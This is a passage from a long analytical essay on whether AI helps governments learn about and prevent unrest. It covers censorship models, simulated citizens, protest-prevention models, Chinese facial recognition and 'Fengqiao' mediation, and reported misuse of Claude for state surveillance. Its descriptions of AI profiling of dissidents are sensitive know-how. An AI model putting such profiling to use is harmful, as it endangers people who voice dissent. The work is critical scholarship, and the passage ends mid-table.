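But such programs learn from what people have written, and frightened people write less of what they think. According to Farrell, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether this matters using 10 million Weibo posts and a program that a Chinese social media company used to score how politically sensitive a post was. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. People had been censoring themselves, so the training data contained few examples of what they would write once they stopped.

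Training the program on more posts from China hardly helped. It improved significantly when Yang added uncensored posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users. More open societies were therefore supplying the censor with examples that China no longer produced.

Collecting more data of the same kind does little to correct the estimate. Suppose 40 per cent of villagers blame the gates for the floods but only one in ten of them says so online, while everyone else blames the rain and posts freely. Then for every 60 people who post blaming the rain, 4 post blaming the gates, or about 6 per cent of those who post. Reading a hundred times as many posts would only give a more precise estimate of that 6 per cent. The share would be the same if 25 per cent of villagers blamed the gates and one in five of them said so. The ministry can't tell these cases apart from the posts alone, because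 it would also need to know how many of the people who blame the gates keep quiet.

Yang tested how well AI can censor, not how well it can inform a ruler. The two tasks overlap, since a program that fails to recognise angry posts cannot count them either. But an official who wants a rough idea of the public mood can tolerate more mistakes than a censor who has an hour to stop a slogan from spreading.

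Newer language models may have narrowed the gap. They are trained on a great deal of uncensored text from around the world and can often interpret a pun or code word from its context. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, told TechCrunch that a model trained on the leaked instructions would make censorship much more efficient and precise. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, describes how quickly the systems can now act. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about living to 150. WeChat users then found that private messages joking about immortality never reached their friends.

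Law still thinks the basic problem remains. People inside China invent code words that rarely appear on foreign platforms, so imported data is only partly useful, and human censors still decide the ambiguous cases. He cites the blank sheets of paper used in protests in 2022, which the authorities were slow to deal with. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who hopes that censorship will fail, and he reports no new experiment on the latest models. Jennifer Pan, another of the censorship researchers, told Truex that nobody yet knows whether AI will make it easier for governments to sort through information, because it also produces so much more of it. Even a much better model could interpret only what people write, so it would miss the opinions they decided to keep to themselves.

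### Rulers misled by their own systems

A government's own officials can also make its data wrong. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued that AI could distort a dictator's decisions. Officials will manipulate a statistic that affects their careers, and a program trained on it will learn from their lies. Farrell later called the paper's arguments plausible claims, which Yang's study then supported with evidence.

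The error can get worse over time. Suppose the ministry trains a program to sort complaints by urgency, using old letters graded by district officers. The officers always marked letters about floods as trivial because they did not want trouble. The program learns to rank these letters low, nobody answers them, and the villagers stop writing. The next version learns from even fewer letters about floods and ranks them lower still. Democracies have also had biased programs, but newspapers and courts there are more likely to expose the problem than in a dictatorship, where people who could explain what is wrong may be afraid to speak.

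Officials can also use an information system for their own purposes. During the pandemic, a coloured code on people's phones showed whether they might be infected and determined where they could go. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red in 2022 to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. In the capital, those red codes looked like information about the virus. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that automated systems can make bad information look like hard data, so that leaders mistake it for knowledge.

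### Simulated citizens

An AI system could also answer surveys in people's place. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of real Americans and asked it how each would vote. Its answers closely matched the survey results for many groups. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted people's answers to a standard survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A government could ask such simulations thousands of questions in an afternoon without anyone finding out.

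Other researchers are less confident. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated respondents' answers were roughly right on average but varied too little. The answers also changed with the wording of the instructions and from one month to the next. A survey that understates variation is a poor guide to unrest, since in Kuran's model a few people with unusually low thresholds can start a revolt.

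In a repressive country the simulations would also reproduce the omissions and propaganda in their sources, so a ruler who questioned them might get back some of his own propaganda. For *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained simple language programs on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese Wikipedia. The two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) reports that ChatGPT praised Mao more when asked about him in Chinese than in English. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that governments influence these models by controlling the media.

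Interviews like Park's would avoid some of this, but only if people told the interviewer the truth. The simulations would also go out of date. If the ministry installed a new gate that flooded a different field, the farmer would know the next morning, but his simulation would still be based on what he said before the gate was installed.

### What would a fully informed ruler do?

Even if all of these instruments worked perfectly, and a ruler knew every grievance in the country and how much each person minded, he would still need a reason to act.

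A ruler's own interests sometimes give him a reason to correct a policy. Olson argued in 1993 that a ruler who expects to stay in power and takes a steady share of what people produce gains when they prosper. Suppose a new schedule for opening a dam's gates would save crops worth 10 million dollars a year, and the ruler takes 30 per cent of the harvest in tax. He would gain 3 million, so he would adopt the schedule if it cost him 2 million in lost electricity sales. If it cost him 4 million, he would keep the old schedule, although the country would be 6 million better off with the new one.

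Fear of revolt might give a ruler another reason to help, but better information can then lead him to help less. In the example of the 100 villages, a government that knows 90 are desperate, but not which, helps all 100. If it could identify the 90 without allowing any protest, it would help only those and save the cost of helping the other ten. Those ten may be flooded just as badly but be too small or too frightened to revolt, so they get help only while the government can't tell which villages are desperate.

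A ruler can learn of a mistake from polls and programs that read people's posts, but these cannot remove him if he chooses not to correct it. Hollyer and colleagues describe elections and mass unrest as two ways for the public to discipline its leaders, each of which can partly replace the other. A ruler may also correct mistakes because he is conscientious or wants to be remembered well. But the Chinese regulators in the pollution experiment had hourly readings from the factories, and many acted only after someone complained in public.

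## What is lost when unrest is prevented before it forms?

In March 2011, the government of Zimbabwe saw signs that the opposition was planning a march. Police arrested organisers, riot squads took up positions, and no march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, Zimbabwean soldiers fired on crowds in front of journalists' cameras. The United States only expressed concern about the first episode, but it imposed new sanctions in response to the second.

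The government stayed in power both times, but the crowds of 2018 showed it that many people rejected the election result strongly enough to face soldiers. In 2011 it learned that somebody had planned a march but never found out how many people would have come.

### Why the remaining protests come as a surprise

Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of Repression*, start from these two episodes and build a model of a government that can block protests in advance. People in the model sometimes have a grievance that would bring them onto the streets if someone organised them. The opposition can announce a protest openly, which costs it nothing, or plan one in secret, which takes effort. The government looks for signs of either and can block a protest, for instance by closing squares or shutting down the internet. Blocking disrupts business and ties up the police, so the government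 does it only when the probability of a protest is above

*c* = *ρ* / *L*,

where *ρ* is the cost of blocking and *L* is what the government expects to lose if the protest goes ahead.

Suppose that blocking a protest harms the government by 2 units and a protest harms it by 10. It then blocks whenever it thinks a protest is more than 20 per cent likely. It would block any announced protest, so nobody announces one. Organisers who plan in secret succeed only if they leave so few clues that the government puts the chance at 20 per cent or less. Every protest that happens is therefore one that the government thought unlikely. After the failed march of 2011, the Zimbabwean political scientist John Makumbe predicted that protest would come and that the state would be "caught napping".

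If the government stood to lose 40 units from a protest, it would block whenever it put the chance of one above 5 per cent, and the protests that got through would be even harder to predict. If it lost more by blocking a protest than by allowing it, it would block nothing, and organisers would publish the time and place.

A government that prevents protests before they form cannot check its own forecasts. Suppose it closes a square whenever its informers report a 25 per cent chance of a protest. If they are right, about three in four of the closures are unnecessary, but the government can't tell which. If they exaggerate and the true chance is 2 per cent, it sees the same empty square and has no way to detect the error.

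The government in this model, like the simulated authority of Daymude and colleagues, gains nothing from hearing a complaint. A real government that blocks a protest loses what the protesters would have told it. It may still get a little of that information, since police who arrest the schoolteacher before her meeting will probably find her list of flood dates. But they are looking for her friends' names, and the list is likely to end up in a security file that no engineer reads.

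### An index of prevention

Nobody can count the protests a government prevented, so Andirin and colleagues measured how predictable the protests that did happen were. They used alerts that Crisis24, a risk-management company, sent to business travellers and other clients from 2010 to 2019. A country scores 0 in any month when Crisis24 warned of a protest at least a day ahead, because a government set on prevention would presumably have known about that protest and blocked it. It scores 1 in all other months.

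A country where everyone is content would also score 1, so the researchers treat the index as an upper limit on how ready a government is to prevent protest. They also tried forecasting protests from news reports, social media and internet searches, but this hardly changed the results.

Natural disasters provided the first check on the alerts, because other people measure them with instruments. Crisis24 flagged a disaster in 89 per cent of the country-months with the most severe events, against 38 per cent for American government travel advisories. Its coverage of protests is patchier. It reported only 24 per cent of the big-city protests in a specialist's database on Iran, although 89 per cent of the protests it did report there also appear in that database.

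The index also tracked several known crackdowns. In Bahrain it rose while martial law was in force, from March to June 2011, even though people went on protesting all year. Thailand's government lifted martial law in April 2015, but restrictions on protest continued, and the index stayed high for much of that year. Across seven such episodes, the index rose by an average of 0.37 in the six months after repression tightened. The researchers dated the tightening partly by their own reading of events. With the official dates of martial law and emergencies, the average rise was only 0.15 and could have been due to chance.

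Foreign governments were more likely to announce sanctions over human rights or democracy in the month after a government had used arrests or violence against protesters. The increase was equal to 79 per cent of the usual rate, which is 0.65 per cent a month. High levels of prevention, which is harder to see, were not followed by a similar increase, but the estimates are imprecise and the difference between the two could be due to chance. In the model, a government prevents more unrest when visible violence has worse consequences for it. Sanctions that punish only violence might therefore encourage a government to arrest organisers earlier, though the study does not test whether this has happened.

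Governments with more money also did more to prevent unrest. When world prices for a country's commodity exports rose by about 10 per cent, its prevention index rose by about 4.5 percentage points. Repression in one country seldom affects world commodity prices, so the money probably caused the prevention rather than the reverse. Andirin and colleagues found no similar pattern for visible suppression, and growth in the economy as a whole had no clear effect on prevention. They suggest that a richer government has more to lose and can better afford to keep control. If so, rulers may receive fewer warnings of their mistakes when they have more money to correct them.

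### Banned protests that go ahead

A government that fails to stop a protest can still weaken the protesters' message. In many countries organisers need a permit, and officials publicise their refusals to grant one. Tertytchnaya estimates in *This Rally Is Not Authorized* that about one in three protests in Russia in 2017 went ahead without permission.

On 12 June that year, supporters of Alexei Navalny protested against corruption in 207 places. Officials approved some protests and refused others, and in Kazan people had to gather at seven in the morning. About two weeks later, pollsters asked a national sample to rate their approval of the protesters from 1 to 4. The average was about 2.7 where the protest had permission and 2.3 where it did not. Protesters lost approval where they had no permission, even though most Russians agreed that government corruption was unacceptable.

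Officials might have refused permits mainly where people already disliked Navalny, so Tertytchnaya ran an experiment in September 2020 in which 1,605 people read about an imaginary protest. About 47 per cent supported the protest if officials had authorised it, and 38 per cent if they had not. Reading that protesters had clashed with police reduced support by a similar amount. The refusal made no difference to people who rejected the idea that protesters must always obey the law.

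Refusing a permit lowered approval of the officials who refused it by more than it lowered approval of the protesters. Tertytchnaya expects refusals to lower approval of protesters only where the state grants some permits, because if it refuses every critic, people can infer nothing about the critics from a refusal.

Mill's and Lohmann's arguments both depend on bystanders learning from other people's dissent. A bystander who dismisses marchers as lawbreakers seems less likely to ask whether they are right about corruption, though the experiment measured approval, not beliefs about corruption.

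### What slower correction costs

Suppose that the dam's gates wear away the riverbank, so that the floods do 1 unit of harm in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on until someone finds the cause. Each year there is a probability *p* that someone finds it, and the ministry then changes the schedule at once. The chance that the mistake lasts into year *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t* − 1), so the expected total harm is

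1 + 2(1 − *p*) + 3(1 − *p*)² + … = 1/*p*².

If *p* is 0.5, the floods last two years and do 4 units of harm on average. If preventing protest cuts *p* to 0.05, they last twenty years and do 400 units on average. The mistake lasts ten times as long but does a hundred times the harm, because each extra year is worse than the one before.

| Chance of finding the error each year | Average years until then | Total harm at a steady 1 unit a year | Total harm if it grows by 1 unit a year |
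|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 | 400 |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions. If the mistake does the same harm each year, cutting *p* to a tenth makes the total harm only ten times as great. A mistake that gets worse may also become easier to notice, so *p* could rise over the years. The ministry may find the mistake and not correct it. If a government can also learn from good flood gauges, preventing protests might lower *p* only to 0.4.

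The calculation also leaves out the harm that unrest does. Suppose one such mistake begins every year. In the long run, these mistakes do 4 units of harm a year if *p* is 0.5, and 400 if *p* is 0.05. If preventing unrest lowers *p* from 0.5 to 0.05, it is worthwhile only if the unrest would do more than 396 units of harm a year, about a hundred times as much as the mistakes do when people are free to protest. But if *p* falls only to 0.4, the threshold is 2.25 units a year, and even modest disorder could justify prevention.

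The answer changes again if free protest brings a 1 in 100 chance each year of a civil war that does 50,000 units of harm. The expected harm from war is then 500 units a year, which outweighs even the larger loss from undetected mistakes. This is roughly Hobbes's argument, and it assumes that prevention removes the risk of war.

A ruler will usually have more reason than his country to prevent unrest, because unrest threatens him directly and floods do not. If he feels only 1 per cent of the harm from his mistakes, he will prefer prevention once unrest does him about 4 units of harm a year.

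### Does suppressed conflict build up?

Some writers argue that prevention only postpones unrest and makes it worse when it comes. If they are right, prevention protects poorly against civil war. Coser, the sociologist who wrote of "safety valves", made a version of this argument in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). In a passage that appears in *Sociological Theory*, he wrote that members of close-knit groups tend to suppress hostile feelings because acting on them seems dangerous to the relationship, and that the hostility therefore accumulates and intensifies.

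Coser thought rigid societies run a similar risk. In flexible societies, according to a passage RESDAL quotes, many conflicts cut across each other and no single division splits the whole society. A farmer who opposes the factory owners over the dam may side with them over a new railway, so he has reason not to treat them as enemies on every issue.

In a 2011 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the Arab uprisings, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, and the political economist Mark Blyth argued that when governments suppress small fluctuations, a country looks calm while hidden risks grow, and that the longer the collapse is delayed, the more harm it does. Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility* includes one of their comparisons, a sand pile that crumbles after someone has kept adding sand. They thought it was as foolish to blame a revolution on the event that set it off as to blame the pile's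 collapse on the last grain.

Taleb went further in an interview with The Global Observatory. Asked whether a country could have too much volatility, he said the opposite was true and compared politics to forest fires. Small fires do little harm, he said, but if people put out every one, the first fire they cannot control destroys the whole forest.

Preventing unrest stores up trouble only if people stay angry. Suppose a government's mistakes add 10 units of grievance each year. If a fifth of all grievance fades each year, as people forget, adapt or move away, the total never rises above 50. If only a fiftieth fades, it can reach 500, and if none fades it grows without limit. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly grievance fades, which nobody has measured well. In Kuran's threshold model, a trivial event can set off a revolt, so a sudden revolt doesn't prove that grievance had been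 building for a long time.

### Forests, lakes and machines

The ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe made a related argument about natural resources in 1996. Agencies that hold one thing steady, for example by putting out every fire or spraying insects every year, often succeed at first. But dead wood builds up on the forest floor, or the trees grow thick with the foliage the insects eat. Meanwhile, the agencies get better at their routines and pay less attention to everything else.

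In 2015, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues used mathematical models of a polluted lake, a harvested wild population and a grazed rangeland to study the effects of smoothing out short-term variation. In all three, policies that did this could make the system more likely to cross a threshold and change for the worse. Smoothing could also hide the warning signs. A lake near such a threshold tends to recover more slowly from each disturbance, and managers can see this only if they let some disturbances happen.

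The comparison with forests has the same weakness as the Duke of Shao's comparison with a river, because anger does not always build up as dead wood does. A small fire also uses up its fuel, whereas a small protest removes a grievance only if the government acts on it. Otherwise, the protesters go home with the same complaint and more experience of organising. Even in forests, frequent small fires do not always prevent large ones. They do in some dry pine forests, but the forests around Yellowstone had huge fires every few centuries long before anyone tried to put fires out.

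Engineers know a different problem, which arises when a controller works too well. Suppose that a province has tension *y* this month and the police respond with force *u*. Next month's tension, apart from chance events, is

*a* × *y* − *b* × *u*,

where *a* is how much of the tension would carry over by itself and *b* is how much each unit of force reduces it. If the police always use one unit of force for each unit of tension, next month's tension is (*a* − *b*) × *y*. Their records show that *a* − *b* is 0.3, so tension dies down quickly. But the records cannot show whether *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, or *a* is 1.3 and *b* is 1. In the first case tension would fade without any police at all, and in the second it would grow by 30 per cent a month. Another ten years of records would not help, because the police have never varied their response.

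Engineers solve this by deliberately varying the control a little. If the police used half as much force, 55 per cent of the tension would carry over in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, so officials could tell which kind of province they had.

But people, unlike machines, notice when someone is testing them. If the police ease off, some people will suspect a trap and others will seize what they think is a brief chance, so the test may not show how they would behave if the change were permanent. An engineer also usually knows what the machine is for, whereas a government that aims only at quiet may have the wrong goal.

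The engineering argument is more convincing than the one about forests because it doesn't assume that anger builds up. Even if people forget their grievances within a year, a government that always prevents protest cannot learn whether it needs to. It will tend to credit its police with the calm and be afraid to relax its controls.

### Repressive states that last

In 2007 Taleb wrote that Syria and Saudi Arabia ran a greater risk of chaos than Italy, despite Italy's constant political turmoil. *The Calm Before the Storm*, his 2015 essay with Gregory Treverton, repeated this prediction and argued that the best sign of future stability is moderate volatility in the fairly recent past. Syria's 2011 uprising became a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Taleb told Knowledge at Wharton that people who knew the region well could have predicted the Arab revolts, though many specialists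 later admitted that they had missed them.

Saudi Arabia had little unrest that same year, and the monarchy was still in power long afterwards. The government banned demonstrations, and the king announced about 130 billion dollars of spending on housing, wages and benefits. Taleb's prediction had no date, so he could reply that the Saudi collapse is still to come. He could say the same about any government that survives, which makes the claim very hard to test.

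North Korea is even stronger evidence against the idea that suppressed grievances must eventually lead to revolt. One family has ruled it since 1948. A famine in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of people without causing any revolt large enough for outsiders to confirm. The country does fit the argument that harm adds up when mistakes are corrected slowly. A government can keep to a terrible mistake for years and stay in power while its people suffer.

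Some evidence also counts against the claim that a longer calm leads to a worse collapse. East Germany had no mass uprising for thirty-six years after 1953, and the 1989 uprising was almost bloodless. In Syria, the army crushed a revolt in the city of Hama in 1982, and twenty-nine years of relative quiet followed before the civil war. How the security forces responded to protesters seems to have mattered much more than how long the calm had lasted. Open political conflict does not guarantee safety either. Before its fifteen-year civil war began in 1975, Lebanon had competitive elections, a lively press and constant quarrels between its factions.

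A few cases chosen for contrast cannot settle the question. They suggest that a long calm is weak evidence of stability, which is the more cautious part of Taleb and Blyth's argument, but they give little support to the idea that preventing unrest reliably ends in an explosion of unrest.

### Settling disputes before they spread

A government can also prevent unrest by dealing with what people are angry about. China's leaders say this is the purpose of the "Fengqiao experience", which takes its name from a township in Zhejiang province. In 1963, during a campaign against supposed class enemies, officials reported that the township's residents had watched and criticised them without rounding anyone up. Mao recommended the method to the rest of the country. Xi Jinping revived it in 2013, and local officials are now told to put mediation first and solve problems on the spot.

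*Going Xianzhong Mode* (Thornton, 2025) describes how this works. New county centres bring together mediators, legal advisers and officials who receive petitions. Grid-workers, who each cover a small block of households, look for and report disputes, and police in some cities use artificial intelligence. One slogan is that small matters should not leave the village and big ones should not leave the township.

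Some of this prevention can work by remedying the grievance. If a mediator gets an employer to pay the wages he owes, the workers no longer have a reason to march. If the mediator instead obstructs the workers by wearing them down until they drop the claim, the county can still report a peaceful resolution. One study followed nearly fifty conflicts that grid-workers and other local staff had referred to a county centre, and found only fourteen successful agreements. Thornton says this was partly because none of the local staff involved had the powers of a judge or prosecutor.

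The policy came under more scrutiny after 11 November 2024, when a 62-year-old man drove a car into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai and killed at least 35 of them. Police said he was angry about his divorce settlement. Chinese people call such attacks "revenge against society", and by one count there were seventeen mass attacks that year, the most since at least 2000. Xi called for stronger prevention of risks at their source, and the Ministry of Public Security told local governments to follow the Fengqiao experience.

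Local officials began to look for people with "five losses", such as failed investments, broken relationships or mental disorders. In one part of Suzhou, 3,800 officials, police and grid-workers registered 81,000 residents and found 83 who fitted the description, 48 of them because of failed investments. At that rate, China would have about 1.4 million such people. Even if people on such a list had carried out all seventeen of the year's attacks, the list would have included more than 80,000 people for each attack.

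An official notice promised these people help and support, and someone who has lost his savings might well welcome a visit from an official who can recover some of the money. But in one Guangdong township, officials investigated 39 people because they had petitioned the authorities or been involved in earlier incidents. In Ji'nan, grid-workers assessed people's mental health at their doors and confiscated their knives. If petitioning can put someone on a list of dangerous people, fewer people will petition.

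Thornton argues that the policy makes matters worse by stigmatising people who are already isolated. She cites the historian Sun Peidong, who sees the attacks as partly a reaction to repression, including the silencing of dissent. On this view, the attacks come from suppressed conflict for which people have no other outlet.

The evidence for that is thin. Countries with free speech also have mass killings, and many of the Chinese attackers were angry about private matters such as a divorce or a withheld diploma. The yearly totals are small, with seventeen attacks in 2024 and sixteen in the previous peak year, and censorship probably hides some cases. How the public feels about being watched is also unclear. Thornton cites one study in which Chinese people found an intrusive state reassuring, but also a 2018 national survey suggesting that close neighbourhood policing can make people trust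 local institutions less and feel less safe.

Even a fair local settlement can hide a mistake from the people who could correct it. Suppose that mediators in each of the eleven flooded villages persuade the electricity company to pay for the lost crops. The farmers are satisfied for now, and nobody marches. But if the ministry never hears about the disputes, it can't see that all eleven are about the same gates, and the company goes on opening them at night.

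## Can AI systems foresee and prevent unrest?

Finding angry people by knocking on doors takes thousands of officials, and police forces hope that AI can do much of this work. Some of the systems they discuss are in daily use, while others exist only in a patent or in the minutes of a research meeting. Matching a known organiser's face in a crowd is much easier than predicting which of a million people will become organisers next year, since those people may not have decided yet.

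### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI can prevent unrest concerns the easier task. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020 in Chinese prefectures, most of which are cities and their surrounding countryside. They matched these events with local police and other security agencies' contracts for facial recognition.

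The researchers first asked whether unrest leads agencies to buy more of the software. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next three months. Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both, so they also measured the effect of unrest that the weather helped to bring about. When people were protesting somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether people also protested in a particular place, and the police have no obvious reason to buy software because of a storm. This method gave an effect of 0.35 to 0.38. But it splits the data at random, and the median estimate across a hundred splits was 0.24.

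Agencies buy more of the software where there is more unrest, which makes it harder to tell whether the software then reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how strongly unrest responded to the weather in places with more and less of it. Weather that favours protest had about a quarter less effect where security agencies already had one standard deviation more facial recognition. It had at most half as much effect where they had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no clear difference. Nor did AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks, which counts against the possibility that places with more facial recognition were just better run.

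The weather varied by chance, but the agencies chose what to buy, so some other difference between the places could explain part of the result. In the simplest version of the test, the reduction of a quarter is statistically significant only at the loose threshold of 10 per cent. In average weather, more facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest, so the software seems to have made flare-ups smaller without making places calmer in general. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

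The study also can't show how the software worked. Police may have identified people at one protest and kept them away from the next, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them. Neither explanation requires the software to predict anything. The results were similar for protests and for public demands, such as those for aid or a change of policy, so local governments that bought the software may have received fewer of the demands from which they could have learned what was wrong.

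The contracts also helped the industry. Firms that won their first contract after a period of unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, and their chance of starting to export roughly tripled.

### What security agencies already do with AI

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems that states have deployed, including licence-plate readers in the United States, a Russian surveillance system called Sfera and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found the features that help such systems serve authoritarian ends in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ between the two. One was safeguards that exist only on paper, as when staff are supposed to check a system's output but don't.

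Many uses of these systems are reactive. In 2019 cameras in the Moscow underground identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that he later won a case at the European Court of Human Rights. The Chinese platform also picks out people who have not protested. According to documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training". Nobody has shown that these people were planning any unrest.

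Language models have made it easier to search what people write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases in which people linked to governments used Claude, the company's language model, for surveillance. Users in China had it score posts by political sensitivity and suggest people to place under "control", which could mean questioning them or following their movements more closely. An Iranian unit used it to analyse hundreds of thousands of posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. In China, a single office now did intelligence work on religious affairs that had once occupied many teams of analysts, and it produced thousands of investigations a month.

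Most of the targets belonged to groups these governments had long watched, such as Tibetans, Falun Gong members and Iranian dissidents abroad. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said AI was making surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Anthropic banned the accounts, but Mali's government went on to run its surveillance platform with other models. These are Anthropic's own findings, which outsiders can't easily check. They show that agencies use AI to choose targets, but not how often it chooses the right ones.

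### Patents and research notes

China Media Project reported that in December 2025 the Fujian Police Academy published a method for detecting "potential mass incidents", an official term that covers protests, strikes and riots. Software would analyse data from sound sensors, cameras and official reports, and alert the police as soon as an unusual crowd began to form. If it missed an incident, it would review the recordings to improve.

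The software could learn from protests it missed, but not from its false alarms. If police disperse a crowd that was only waiting for a concert, they can't check whether the forecast was right, just as they couldn't if they had closed the square in advance.

The Fujian system would look for crowds, but two universities have proposed systems that rate individuals. A university in Chongqing designed its system for petitioners, who ask the state to right a wrong done to them by an official or another citizen. Cameras and microphones in the rooms where petitioners meet officials would detect strong emotion and warn the police. The system would also count a petitioner as high-risk if she had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had gone more than a year without steady work, was homeless, or had not left home for seven days or more.

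In a patent, Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's GPT models to predict incidents from reports about people's personalities, long-term emotional states and exposure to "negative cultural influences". The risk factors it listed include a criminal record, drug use, serious mental illness and tense relations with family members. A patent shows only that someone thought the idea worth claiming, and China Media Project leaves open whether police will ever use these systems.

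Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship systems at home and abroad, had reached the research stage in using AI to predict people's behaviour. Its internal files, 572 gibibytes in all, leaked in September 2025 (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026, *Geedge Cases*). Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas*, reviewed the minutes and progress reports of its research teams. The teams were exploring whether language models could combine location histories, contacts and browsing into profiles of people the company considered "harmful", and so anticipate what those people might do next and with whom.

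Benson and Goldstein write that the current capabilities of AI systems meant to predict dissent are unclear, and that their predictions may be less accurate than their designers hope. A headline such as NDTV's *Geedge Networks develops AI tech to predict potential government dissenters in China* makes Geedge's technology sound closer to a finished product than it was.

The work needs a lot of advanced chips. The United States restricted sales of the best ones to China in October 2022, and a year later also restricted the weaker versions that manufacturers had designed to get around the first rule. In 2024 Geedge's researchers discussed "GPU limitations", meaning a shortage of these chips. The company then relied more on knowledge graphs, which are databases of links between people, places and events, and looked for ways to use its existing chips more efficiently.

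Benson and Goldstein infer that the controls slowed the company down, and they use the case to argue for stricter ones. The timing fits, but companies also choose knowledge graphs because they are cheap to run and easy to check. The newest files are from 2024, so they don't cover what Geedge has built since. The United States has allowed sales of some better chips to approved Chinese customers, though Beijing blocked the first orders to encourage domestic production. An agency also may not need many chips of its own, because it could use a foreign company's model over the internet, as the people in Anthropic's report did.

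### Watching protesters in democracies

In September 2026 French students began protesting over teacher shortages, decaying schools and the online system that allocates places in higher education. The yellow vests joined them on 17 October, when the interior ministry counted 550,000 people in 110 marches. Mushro (2026), in *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent*, writes that the government was using spyware on organisers' phones, taking down apps, and scanning crowds with algorithmic cameras for possible "violent events".

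Mushro's article is an opinion essay, and its claim about spyware in particular needs stronger evidence, such as a forensic examination of the phones. Researchers at Citizen Lab did this kind of work in Spain and found that at least 65 people connected to the Catalan independence movement had been targeted with spyware. The claim about cameras is easier to believe. A law for the 2024 Olympics let French police test software designed to detect crowd surges, abandoned bags and similar events without recognising faces, and an official evaluation found that it worked unevenly.

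Even if all of Mushro's claims are right, the surveillance did not keep the protests small. Police also hardly needed AI to learn where people might go, because the protesters had marked roundabouts, toll booths and refineries on a public online map.

In the United States, police have monitored people who object to AI data centres. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a bulletin from an intelligence centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department. Its analysts warned in December 2025 that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning the kind of speech and protest the constitution protects, as an indicator of risk. Their examples included an internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references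 to the novel *Dune*. The analysts admitted that they had no specific information about any plan to attack a data centre in the area.

Sledge and Biddle describe police searching social media but do not report that an AI system chose the posts. The bulletin went to police agencies across the country. It was not intended for the planning boards and councils that usually decide whether a data centre gets built, so what the analysts learned about local objections was unlikely to influence those decisions.

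Companies also watch protesters. Boguslaw (2026) claimed in a magazine article, *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, that the company was building an extensive system to track people who oppose the rapid development of AI, and that it was taking a "pre-crime" approach. The article appeared on 9 September 2026, the day before Anthropic published its findings on state surveillance. Boguslaw relied on a podcast interview with two of Anthropic's security managers, a job advertisement that listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, and earlier press reports. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

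In the interview, one manager said a monitoring service had given the company an hour's notice that organisers had moved a protest to an earlier time. Staff then took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Boguslaw also quotes a manager who wanted security work to become more "predictive and preventative". These remarks support the claim that the company follows protests near its staff, but they do not show that it has a program for predicting who will become an activist, or that it has stopped anyone from protesting.

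Anthropic has also reported a man to the police for telling Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and he was never charged. A death threat is not dissent, but a company that reports threats has to guess which ones are serious. The law professor Eric Goldman had some sympathy for the company, because one that says nothing could be liable if a crime follows. He also warned that as AI companies became more disliked, they would feel more pressure to report people who shouldn't be targets, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*.

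### One organiser in ten thousand people

Suppose a ministry wants to find 100 people who are secretly organising a protest in a province of a million. Its program flags 90 per cent of the organisers and only 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore finds 90 organisers and misses ten, but it also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged is an organiser.

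A program like this usually gives each person a score, and officials decide how high the score must be before they act. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". The table shows what might happen as the ministry raises the score it requires. All the rows are invented, and the second is the case above.

| Score required | Organisers flagged | Other people flagged | Share of the list who are organisers |
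|---|---|---|---|
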